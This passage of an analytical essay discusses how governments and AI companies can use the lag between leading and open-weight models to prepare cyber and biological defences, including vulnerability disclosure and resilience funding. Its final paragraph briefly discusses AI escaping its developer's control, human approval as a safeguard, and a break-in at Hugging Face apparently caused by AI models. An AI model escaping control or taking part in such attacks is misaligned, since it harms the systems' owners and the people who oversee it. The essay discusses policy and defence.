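There are good reasons to begin with a small group, since a full description would help attackers and a few large companies can protect many customers by upgrading their own services. But those reasons apply mainly to the technical details. The companies and the government could have published clearer advice about which systems to upgrade first, and a date by which they expected to explain the problem.

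Telling the government first also creates a conflict of interest, because the NSA breaks other people's codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. The agency did warn the public this time, but the discovery dates are secret, so outsiders can't tell how long it waited.

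Leading companies might not report what they find at all. A discovery may embarrass the company, delay a product, or be worth money to a buyer who wants to keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had a strong reason to report what they found, because the same cryptography protects their own systems. Both companies also found weaknesses, which illustrates why a company with several close rivals can't count on keeping such a secret to itself, whereas a single national project might. A legal duty to report dangerous abilities found in testing would be more reliable than either incentive, and it would apply to only a handful of companies.

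### Short lags and slow defences

If the lag shrinks to two months, there will rarely be time for all four steps. Toner also worries that somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no lag. Governments can delay the release of weights, but preparing before any particular ability appears will help more. Frequent updates, replaceable algorithms and practised recovery plans all make it faster to deploy new defences once they are invented.

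Governments have been slow to pay for this, and Kapoor and Narayanan offer a plausible explanation. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, companies and local services to work together for years, while restricting an AI company may take a single order, as it did with Claude Fable 5. No official can quickly repair the computers of every school and power company, and whoever pays for the work gets little credit for the attacks it prevents.

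Biological threats are harder to prepare for than cyberattacks, because people can't be protected from a new virus overnight, as computers can be with a software update. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. With a lag of ten months or less, that buffer would have ended before the end of 2026, much too soon to develop and distribute a range of new vaccines.

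Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without knowing which model an attacker might use. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for detecting outbreaks, and drugs that work against many viruses. These precautions are sensible, but most take years, and one failure could kill a great many people. The case for keeping weights closed while the defences are unfinished is much stronger for models with the most dangerous biological abilities.

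The strategy works best where a few organisations can install a defence for everybody, as with browsers, phones and large online services. It is less suited to hospitals, factories and small public bodies, which may need years of help, though an early warning can at least help them decide which systems to disconnect or replace first. It also works better for harms that can be repaired, such as the theft of money that a bank can restore, than for permanent ones, such as the leak of a secret.

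This approach offers the least protection against AI that escapes its developer's control. Toner excludes this danger from the argument for adaptation buffers. Bernardi and colleagues suggest some defences, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, but the lag between leaders and followers doesn't provide time to put them in place, because a model can cause this kind of harm as soon as a leading company has built it. Hugging Face didn't have months of warning before July's break-in, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the models responsible.
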